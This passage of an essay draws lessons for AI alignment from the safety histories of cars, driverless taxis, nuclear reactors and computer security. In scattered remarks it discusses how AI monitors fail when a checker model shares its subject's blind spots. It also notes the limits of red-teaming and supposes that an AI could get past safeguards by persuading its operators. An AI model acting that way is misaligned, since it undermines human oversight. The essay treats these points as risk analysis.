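The method assumes that people would have driven the same way without the protection. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks, and that this had cancelled out the benefit of the federal standards. Most later studies have found a much smaller effect, but a model built from crash records would largely miss it.

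Vehicle technology explains only part of the improvement. Kahane calculates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 was 56% less likely to kill its occupants than one from 1955, given the same driver, mileage and roads. Deaths per mile fell by 77% between 1960 and 2012, so other changes must have roughly halved the risk again. Kahane's model leaves out safer roads, campaigns against drunk driving and better emergency medicine, all of which probably helped.

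### Where progress stopped

The estimated death rate per mile for 2025 is the same as the rate in 2011. Between those years, the rate rose by a quarter and annual deaths rose by a third before both fell again. Cars gained a lot of safety technology in those fourteen years, so an industry can keep improving its product without reducing the harm per mile.

People outside the car fared worst. Annual pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links the increase to the growing number of SUVs, whose tall fronts tend to strike a person higher on the body. Researchers have also proposed distracted driving and badly lit roads as causes, but have not settled how much each contributes.

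American safety standards had never done much for pedestrians. Of the 613,501 people Kahane estimated were saved, only 2,935 were outside cars and light trucks. The European Union has made new car models pass pedestrian-impact tests since 2005, while NHTSA proposed a comparable standard only in 2024. Car buyers may pay for a belt or an airbag because it protects them, but they gain nothing personally from a softer bonnet. AI products could develop the same way, with good protection for paying users and little for everyone else.

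The United States has also fallen behind other rich countries. In 2019 about 11 people per 100,000 died on American roads, more than twice the average for 28 other high-income countries, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Americans drive more than most people, but that explains only part of the gap, because Great Britain's death rate per mile was less than half the American rate. At the British rate per mile, about 20,000 fewer Americans would have died that year. Other countries achieved their lower death rates with measures that American officials know about, such as speed cameras, roundabouts and stricter alcohol limits for drivers.

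### Driverless cars as a test

The first cars, like the first jet airliners, were much more dangerous than later ones. Driverless taxis are a useful test of whether a new AI technology has to be more dangerous at first, because they replace human drivers, whose crash rate is well known.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American self-driving car service. In September 2026 it announced that its cars had been involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the comparison covers 271 million driverless miles.

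Waymo made that comparison itself, but researchers at the IIHS reached a similar result by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo must report even trivial bumps to the government, whereas more than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported to the police. Comparing raw counts would have been unfair to Waymo, so the researchers read the company's incident descriptions and kept only the crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They compared these with police records for human drivers in the same cities, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

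Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is based on 14 crashes, compared with about 75 expected at the human rate. Even if all seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity had injured someone, the reduction would be about 72%.

Some of the advantage has little to do with better driving, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty and had nobody inside to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

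The study shows very little about deaths, because human drivers in the same cities would have had only about one fatal crash in those 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems right for Waymo, but it doesn't hold for the technology as a whole. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes, so judging driverless cars by Waymo alone leaves out the programmes that failed.

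Waymo also expanded slowly, which limited the area that early mistakes could affect. Its driverless cars covered only about 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 70,000 in San Francisco in 2022.

A good safety record in one setting can prove little about another, as Waymo's freeway service showed. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides because its cars had trouble recognising construction zones. It filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, and later resumed the rides. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard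 to public safety" and barred the company from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. Carscoops reports that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on a single day, one of which had no fix yet.

The regulator acted within a week, before anyone had died, a great improvement on the decades it took to get Americans to wear seat belts. The regulator could act this quickly because Waymo needed a permit that officials could change, and because the company controls every car in its fleet.

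### What cars imply for alignment

Forecasts of alignment progress usually estimate what researchers will have discovered by a certain date. The history of the seat belt suggests also estimating how much longer it will take for those discoveries to be used wherever they are needed. If researchers discover an alignment method two years before AI can cause a catastrophe, but developers take three years to adopt it, the method will be in use a year too late.

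AI companies could adopt safety measures much faster than carmakers did. Seat belts work only when people fasten them, so belt laws had to change the habits of more than a hundred million Americans, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI models and each controls its own. But seat belts protected the people who wore them even when others did not, and those who went without mainly endangered themselves. If one badly aligned AI system could cause a catastrophe, adoption by nine out of ten developers would not be enough. Universal adoption would also depend on whether companies and governments have sufficient reason to pursue it.

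Because cars killed people a few at a time, and Americans accepted tens of thousands of deaths a year, researchers had the data to find out what worked, campaigners had time to win their argument, and Congress had the chance to reverse a mistake. The middle view of AI risk depends on harm from AI also arriving a little at a time. If the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover, the delay between inventing a safety remedy and using it becomes a reason for pessimism.

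Unlike aviation, Waymo gives optimists an example of a new AI technology that, from early in its commercial life, caused less harm than the people it replaced. But most driving mistakes are small, and millions of human drivers provide a standard for comparison. A superintelligent system doing work that no person can do would have no such standard. Waymo's first correction for construction zones also failed, and the company can try again because the three cars that entered the closed road near Burlingame hurt nobody.

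## Nuclear power: safety that has to be predicted before it can be measured

Car crashes were so common that researchers could work out which safety features saved lives. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for that, and a government has to decide whether a reactor is safe enough before anyone builds it. Engineers therefore calculate the risk in advance by testing individual parts and modelling how they behave together. AI developers would have to do something similar for any failure too serious to learn about by letting it happen.

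### How little a clean test record proves

Regulators require the most critical systems in an airliner to average at least a billion hours between failures. Downer points out that a single test unit would have to run without failing for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this.

Even that would be weak evidence. If a device fails each trial with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. So an engineer who has seen no failures in n trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand trials, that limit is about one in 333. Showing with the same confidence that a device meets the billion-hour standard would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

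AI developers have an advantage here, because software is easy to copy. A million copies of a model running at once would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks. But this calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which engineers find hard to ensure even for simple machines. To test whether a jet engine can survive hitting a bird, American regulators require a cannon to fire freshly killed birds into a running engine, since thawed birds have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds and at what speed. These details hardly matter for showing that an engine usually survives, but they matter a great deal for a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because a situation that the tests left out could be very rare and still cause most of the failures.

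### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers get around the limits of testing with redundancy, which means adding backup parts that take over when others fail. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), Downer traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. Redundancy makes a machine more reliable and lets regulators claim more reliability than anyone could test. Suppose a pump has a 0.0001 chance of failing when needed, and a second, identical pump can do the same job. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 0.00000001. Supporting the first figure would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and supporting the second would take about 300 million.

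Multiplying is valid only if the pumps fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. If 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both pumps to a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.0001, or 0.000005. Two separate failures add only about 0.000000009 to that chance. The pair is therefore about 500 times more likely to fail than if their failures were independent. Adding more pumps hardly helps if the same cause disables them too.

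| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 200,000 |

In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet stopped over the Indian Ocean after it flew into a cloud of volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after gliding below the ash. On another airliner, the same maintenance staff serviced all three engines and left the seals off the oil lines of each. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. Cables for several separate safety systems ran through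 the same space, so the fire disabled many of those systems together.

Redundant parts can also create new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each of its engines has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten causes an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four.

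Software is the extreme case. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course in 1996 after a number grew too large for its guidance computer, which shut down. The backup was running the same program and had already failed in the same way. Leveson (2020) notes in *Safety III* that redundancy does not protect against software faults or mistakes in a part's design. Similarly, if a developer uses one copy of an AI model to check another's work, both copies will have any blind spots that came from training.

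Using a different model as the checker should help, though probably less than one would expect from multiplying the two models' error rates. In experiments Downer describes, backups built to different designs failed together less often than identical ones, but more often than fully independent ones would have. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they are likely to share some weaknesses. To justify multiplying their error rates, a developer would have to measure how often they fail together. If joint failures are very rare, that takes the large number of trials that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

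### Concorde, and why reactors are not jetliners

Aviation regulators do most of these calculations too, but Downer argues that long service experience with a stable design and a habit of investigating every failure give them something better to rely on. His test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. It needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted down so the pilots could see the runway. Regulators had to judge it largely from tests and models. Only 14 entered service, and one crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing everyone on board.

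Downer counts about 50,000 Concorde flights against 232 million by Boeing 737s over the same period. Both figures look wrong. British Airways alone made nearly 50,000 Concorde flights, so the total including Air France was probably between 80,000 and 90,000. The 737 fleet averaged roughly 2,000 aircraft in those years, and at five or six flights a day each, the total would have been about 110 million. With both numbers corrected, Concorde's crash rate is still about ten times that of ordinary jets.

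One crash is weak evidence, however. Even if Concorde's true rate had been one fatal crash per million flights, it would have had a 5–9% chance of at least one. The history of its tyres supports Downer better than the crash rate does. Concorde took off unusually fast, which put great strain on its tyres, and in 1979 debris from burst tyres pierced a Concorde's fuel tanks at Washington. The Paris crash also began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank. Concorde had never had a fatal crash before then, but by the 3/n rule, even 90,000 flights without one could rule out only rates worse than one in 30,000.

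Reactor safety is harder to establish from operating experience than the safety of Concorde's successors would have been. Downer calculates that even if all of the about 400 reactors operating in 2011 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability regulators require. Reactors also differ in type, in generation and in the changes engineers make for local earthquakes and floods. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how little those designs had in common with plants elsewhere. Downer replies that if one reactor's accident is irrelevant to the others, its years of safe operation are irrelevant to them too.

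He may exaggerate the variety. Leveson writes that the industry relied until recently on a few designs, which let engineers accumulate a lot of experience with them. France went further than most countries and built dozens of closely related reactors. Standardisation helped its engineers learn, but it also exposed the whole fleet to shared faults. In late 2021 the operator, EDF, found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one reactor, and within months it had shut down about a dozen reactors to look for the same problem. An AI company that serves all its customers with one model similarly gathers experience of that model very quickly, but every copy has the same defects.

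### What the 1975 study predicted

The Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a meltdown. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT completed it in 1975, after studying two American plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For each possible mishap, such as a broken pipe, they listed the safety systems that would have to respond and estimated how often each would fail. As a simplified example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. The team added up all the sequences they could think of and estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

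Calculations like this reach a very low accident probability by assuming that a nuclear plant's safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. As Leveson explains, these safeguards include a succession of barriers, such as the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel reactor vessel and the containment building, together with systems that shut the reactor down. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised Rasmussen's method. The panel could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

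Meltdowns have been much more frequent than the estimate. Downer cites one calculation of about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years and another of one per 1,300 to 3,600. The rate depends on how people count meltdowns. Fukushima could count as one meltdown or three, because three cores melted in one accident. Some counts also include partial meltdowns in small early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

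Whether the record refutes Rasmussen depends on the same choices. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years, for which his rate implies 0.7 meltdowns. If Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count as one event each, there were three, and the chance of three or more at his rate was about 4%. Defenders of the study can narrow the test to the United States, which has had one meltdown at a large power reactor in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At his rate, the chance of at least one in that time was more than 20%.

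The narrow test is too generous to the study. Chernobyl's design had little in common with the plants Rasmussen studied, but two of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima belonged to the same General Electric series as Peach Bottom, which he did study. But his team had also drawn attention to small leaks and human error when regulators worried mainly about large pipes bursting, and a small leak and human error then caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The study was more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating the total risk. The same may well prove true of safety cases for AI. If so, developers should value them for the hazards they uncover and distrust the final probability.

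### Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down as intended, but a relief valve that had opened to release pressure failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Misled by their instruments, the operators believed the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

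Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators had also cut back the cooling, but they noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, the NRC demanded better control rooms and training. Operators began to practise on simulators for confusing combinations of faults as well as the large pipe breaks they had mostly trained for.

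Charles Perrow built his theory of normal accidents on the Three Mile Island accident. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues summarise and criticise the theory in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow thought two properties make serious accidents inevitable, or "normal", in some technologies. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device makes the system more complex.

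Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues replied that some organisations handle dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed the good safety records to habits such as paying constant attention to small failures and letting the people who knew most make decisions, whatever their rank. The two camps could read the same long list of near misses with nuclear weapons in opposite ways, as evidence that the world was lucky or that the safeguards worked.

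Leveson and colleagues think Perrow and his critics both classified technologies too loosely. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems he considered more prone to accidents, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining and oil refining, which he rated as less prone, have been far more dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it failed, which would make the theory circular. His critics had a similar problem with air traffic control, which is safe partly because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes.

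The precursor at Davis-Besse also counts against Perrow's reading of Three Mile Island. The operators found the combination of faults hard to understand, but it had happened before and an engineer had described it. The most useful part of Perrow's theory for AI is therefore the advice to look at coupling, which developers can choose. A company can let an AI agent's actions take effect at once, or it can hold the important ones until a person has reviewed them. Review is slower, and commercial pressure works against it.

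### Chernobyl and reactions that feed themselves

A nuclear chain reaction can grow too fast for people to control. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each generation of neutrons is even slightly smaller than the last, and grows exponentially if each is slightly larger. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an account of the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran under a Chicago sports stand in 1942, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how narrow the range of controllable growth is. About 0.65% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. As long as the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep growing, it grows slowly enough to control. Once it can grow without them, it can multiply many times over in a second.

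Fermi let the multiplication factor reach 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase that he had predicted, before he shut it down. He had no containment building and few of the procedures a modern inspector would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that his understanding of the physics kept Chicago safe, and that rules and inspectors could not have replaced it. They admit that he could have been wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, did make a mistake about the physics. They thought one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert, and the bomb released about three times the energy they expected.

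At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the reactor's physics made the safety margin harder to maintain. In most Western reactors, the cooling water also sustains the reaction, so the reaction slows down if the water boils away. In Chernobyl's RBMK design, graphite sustained the reaction and the water absorbed some of the neutrons, so boiling sped up the reaction. Early on 26 April 1986, during a safety test, the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods to keep the reactor running at low power. When they pressed the shutdown button, the graphite sections at the ends of the rods entered the core first and briefly strengthened the reaction. Power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

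The designers knew about both weaknesses. An RBMK at Leningrad had a partial meltdown in 1975. According to *How does an RBMK reactor explode*, an amateur history posted on an internet forum, the reactor's power kept rising for several seconds after the operators pressed the shutdown button, and the authorities then classified the accident. An expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency found in 1992 that tests at a Lithuanian plant had revealed the problem with the rods in 1983. The designers promised changes but did not make them before the Chernobyl accident, and the operators there did not understand the danger. Soviet engineers later altered the fuel and rods of the remaining RBMKs and made the shutdown system much faster. In 1989, nuclear plant operators around the world formed an association to share what they learned.

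Yudkowsky and Soares treat Chernobyl as a warning about any fast, self-amplifying process with a narrow margin for error. They expect self-improving AI to have all three properties. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky adds that the Soviet engineers were better prepared than today's AI companies, because they had handbooks in the control room and a written theory of why the reactor should not explode. The pair's book, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, also describes how hard people find it to believe in a supposedly unthinkable disaster "even after it has begun". Chernobyl's managers, for example, reported for hours that the reactor was intact.

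The comparison has a serious weakness, because engineers can choose a reactor that slows itself down. On 3 April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, American engineers in Idaho tested an experimental reactor called EBR-II by switching off its main coolant pumps at full power, with its automatic shutdown disabled. As the core heated up, it expanded, which weakened the reaction, and the temperature settled without damage. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a well-designed reactor can do this. They argue that it takes the kind of understanding Fermi had, and that AI researchers are "very, very far" from it. They have not shown that AI has a threshold like a reactor's, and nobody has yet demonstrated an AI equivalent of the Idaho test.

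### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started. A reactor still needs cooling for days after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high overtopped defences designed for a wave of less than six metres. It flooded the generators and electrical equipment, most of which were in basements, and three cores melted over the next few days.

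In theory, the plant had enough generators to lose several safely. But they shared a vulnerability to flooding, so a calculation that treated their failures as independent was useless that day. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6, on higher ground, kept working and saved both that reactor and the one next to it. Downer adds that building several reactors on one site let problems spread from one to another.

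TEPCO also had warning of the danger at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but its managers asked for further study and did not raise the defences. After the 2011 accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and created a more independent regulator. The United States required its plants to store portable pumps and generators where a flood or earthquake is unlikely to destroy them.

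Downer expects reactors to suffer from undiscovered errors because so few are running. But in all three of these accidents, people inside the industry had found the critical weakness months or years before. Better prediction would not have prevented the accidents unless somebody had also acted on it. For AI, this suggests that a company's own test results may reveal the cause of a future disaster, and that outsiders should ask what the company did about those results.

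### The optimists' reply

Nuclear power looks far safer than coal or gas. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, counting accidents and air pollution. Gas causes about 2.8 and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The nuclear figure depends on how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands. But reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would add only 0.6 per terawatt-hour, and nuclear power would still be about 40 times safer than coal. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution.

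Optimists can also point out that safeguards can limit harm even when predictions fail. At Three Mile Island, molten fuel reached the bottom of the reactor vessel, but the vessel held and the containment building kept in nearly all the dangerous material. Most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. Chernobyl had no comparable building around its reactor. Rasmussen's estimate, made by multiplying the failure rates of barriers, was doubtful, but the plants did have those barriers. An AI company could also be wrong about how often its models misbehave and still avoid a disaster if it limits what they can do.

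The industry also became better at running its plants. Within nine months of Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies. It then grades the plants and presents the grades to the chief executives in front of their peers. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the 2000s it had fewer than one, and reactors that had once produced less than 60% of their potential output were producing about 90%. Other changes contributed, including stricter regulation and the sale of badly run plants to better operators.

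Nuclear companies cooperated partly because an accident at one of them damaged all the others. *Your Book Review*, an essay on NRC historian Thomas Wellock's history of reactor safety, reports that American support for nuclear power fell from 70–80% in the early 1970s to below 40% after Three Mile Island. AI companies may have a similar reason to cooperate, since a disaster caused by one model could bring restrictions on every developer.

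None of this resolves a pessimist's worry about the worst case. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The plant had been scoring well on the usual measures. Death counts also omit the more than 150,000 people who had to leave their homes around Fukushima. Still, the world could survive these events and learn from them, which pessimists doubt it could do after a failure of superintelligence.

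### An industry that grew slowly, and the push to speed it up

Some of nuclear power's good safety record may be due to how few reactors countries built. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by the end of the century, but the country ended up with 104. At one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, 1,000 reactors would have a meltdown every three years on average, and 104 would have one every 29 years. Slow growth left deaths per terawatt-hour much the same but made disasters less frequent, and it gave engineers time to apply the lessons of one accident before the next.

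A faster industry might have learned faster, as airlines did. France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years and has never had a meltdown in one of that type. But those reactors have run for only a little over 2,000 reactor-years, which by the 3/n rule excludes only meltdown rates above about one per 700 reactor-years. That record is too short to show whether France built both quickly and safely or was partly lucky. AI companies release new models every few months, so they have far less time than reactor builders had to learn from one before they deploy the next.

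The United States is now trying to build reactors faster, partly to meet demand from AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 that may be the biggest change to licensing in a generation. In September the agency proposed a further overhaul, covering both existing and new plants, that is meant to encourage new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

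The first major change to become final under the order came in October 2026. It lets companies support a licence application with test results from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. That condition is essential because a demonstration can confirm the physics, as the Idaho test did, but provides almost no evidence about rare accidents. Two years of operation without an accident rules out only accident rates above about 1.5 a year.

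In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent safety committee. The committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, including reactor technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the change would focus the experts "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman supported it.

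Critics see a wider retreat from long-established safety standards. In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the safety engineers Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to lowering those standards to save time, and to using generative AI to speed up licensing. They also argue that AI companies are pressing for nuclear power sooner than it can be delivered, because new plants often take ten to twenty years. It is too early to know whether the new rules will make reactors more dangerous. Some old requirements may have added cost without adding safety, and accidents are so rare that the effect of dropping those requirements might not show for decades. Meanwhile, much depends on who decides that a reactor is "truly novel", because a company seeking a quick licence has as much reason to present its reactor as a familiar design as Boeing had with the 737 MAX.

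## Computer security: defending against opponents who adapt

Computer security is the work of stopping people from reading, altering or disabling systems they have no right to use. Unlike the earthquakes and corroded pipes that threaten a reactor, these attackers can pick the moment when a system is weakest, and they change their methods when a defence works. The field is the strongest precedent for pessimists about AI, because attackers still routinely break into widely used software despite more than fifty years of work, large budgets and many gifted researchers.

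### What experts knew by 1972

The problem became serious in the 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a conference in 1967 that designers had to treat every user's program as hostile. He estimated that this would probably add no more than 10% to the cost of the central control program (quoted in MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*).

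A Pentagon task force led by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation was less hopeful. Its report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that engineers could secure a closed system, where every user had a security clearance and worked at a protected terminal. They could not yet secure an open one, with uncleared users on unprotected lines. Most computers now connect to the internet, which is an extremely open system.

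Two years later, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, warned that unless designers build security into a system from the start, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Tiger teams, groups of experts who attack a system to test it, had succeeded in every known attempt. Fixing the flaws a team found did not show that it had found them all. Anderson argued that if a team ever failed, the owners still would not know whether the system was secure. AI companies now use similar teams to attack their models before release, and when a team finds nothing, the company still does not know whether the model is secure.

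The panel wanted the Air Force to spend $8 million on research, including work on a "security kernel", a small core program that checks every request for data. If the kernel was small enough, people could verify it thoroughly and worry less about the rest of the system. The Defense Department later published a grading scheme, the Orange Book, to encourage such designs. MacKenzie and Pottinger find that the market undermined attempts to build them. Experts had diagnosed the problem and sketched a remedy within about five years, but most of the industry went without it for decades, as drivers had gone without seat belts.

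### Flaws and losses today

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system's owner meant to prevent. Companies and researchers list the ones they make public in a shared catalogue called CVE. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, stopped trying to analyse every entry in full and, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), now fully analyses only the most dangerous. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 47,800 new entries in 2025 and 106,000 in the first eleven months of 2026.

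These totals are a poor measure of how insecure software is. A flaw enters the catalogue when somebody reports it, which may be years after a programmer made the mistake. Linux developers began issuing their own entries in 2024 and soon created thousands for routine bug fixes. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) attributes more than half of the growth he measured to wider cataloguing of flaws in open-source software.

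Financial losses are a more direct measure of harm. Americans reported almost $20.9 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). But most of this had little to do with faulty software. The Record's *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses* puts the share lost to fraud at 85%. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $8.6 billion lost to investment scams and about $1.7 billion to data breaches of all kinds. Better code does not protect people who are persuaded to send money to a swindler. An AI could likewise try to get past technical safeguards by persuading the people who operate them.

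The reported total leaves out victims who never complained, and a single attack can cause billions of dollars in damage. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread between computers and destroyed their data. The White House estimated the damage worldwide at $10 billion. One of the flaws NotPetya used was in Windows. Microsoft had released a correction, called a patch, more than three months earlier, but users had to install it.

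### Why attackers keep finding a way in

In 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated the attacker's advantage with a simple calculation. *Why Information Security is Hard* describes a hypothetical large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker can test for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for 10 million.

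1. The attacker expects to find 1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 bugs in a year, which is one.
2. The defender expects to find 10,000.
3. The chance that the defender's 10,000 include the attacker's one is 10,000 in a million, or 1%.

Anderson's paper has the defender finding 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them, but his assumptions imply the smaller numbers, which strengthen his point. A defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources still leaves the attacker's bug unfixed 99% of the time. Anderson recognised that perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security. The attacker would then need to do a hundred times as much testing, which is still only a hundredth of the defender's.

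Patches would gradually reduce the number of bugs if programs stayed the same, but companies keep adding features, which introduce new bugs. An airliner's record remains informative because manufacturers change the design little, whereas a web browser gets new code every few weeks.

Anderson thought bad incentives did at least as much damage as technical difficulty. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries spent more on security than American banks but suffered much more fraud, because they had little reason to spend the money well. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear all the harm that results. Someone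 might pay $100 to protect a home computer, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon.

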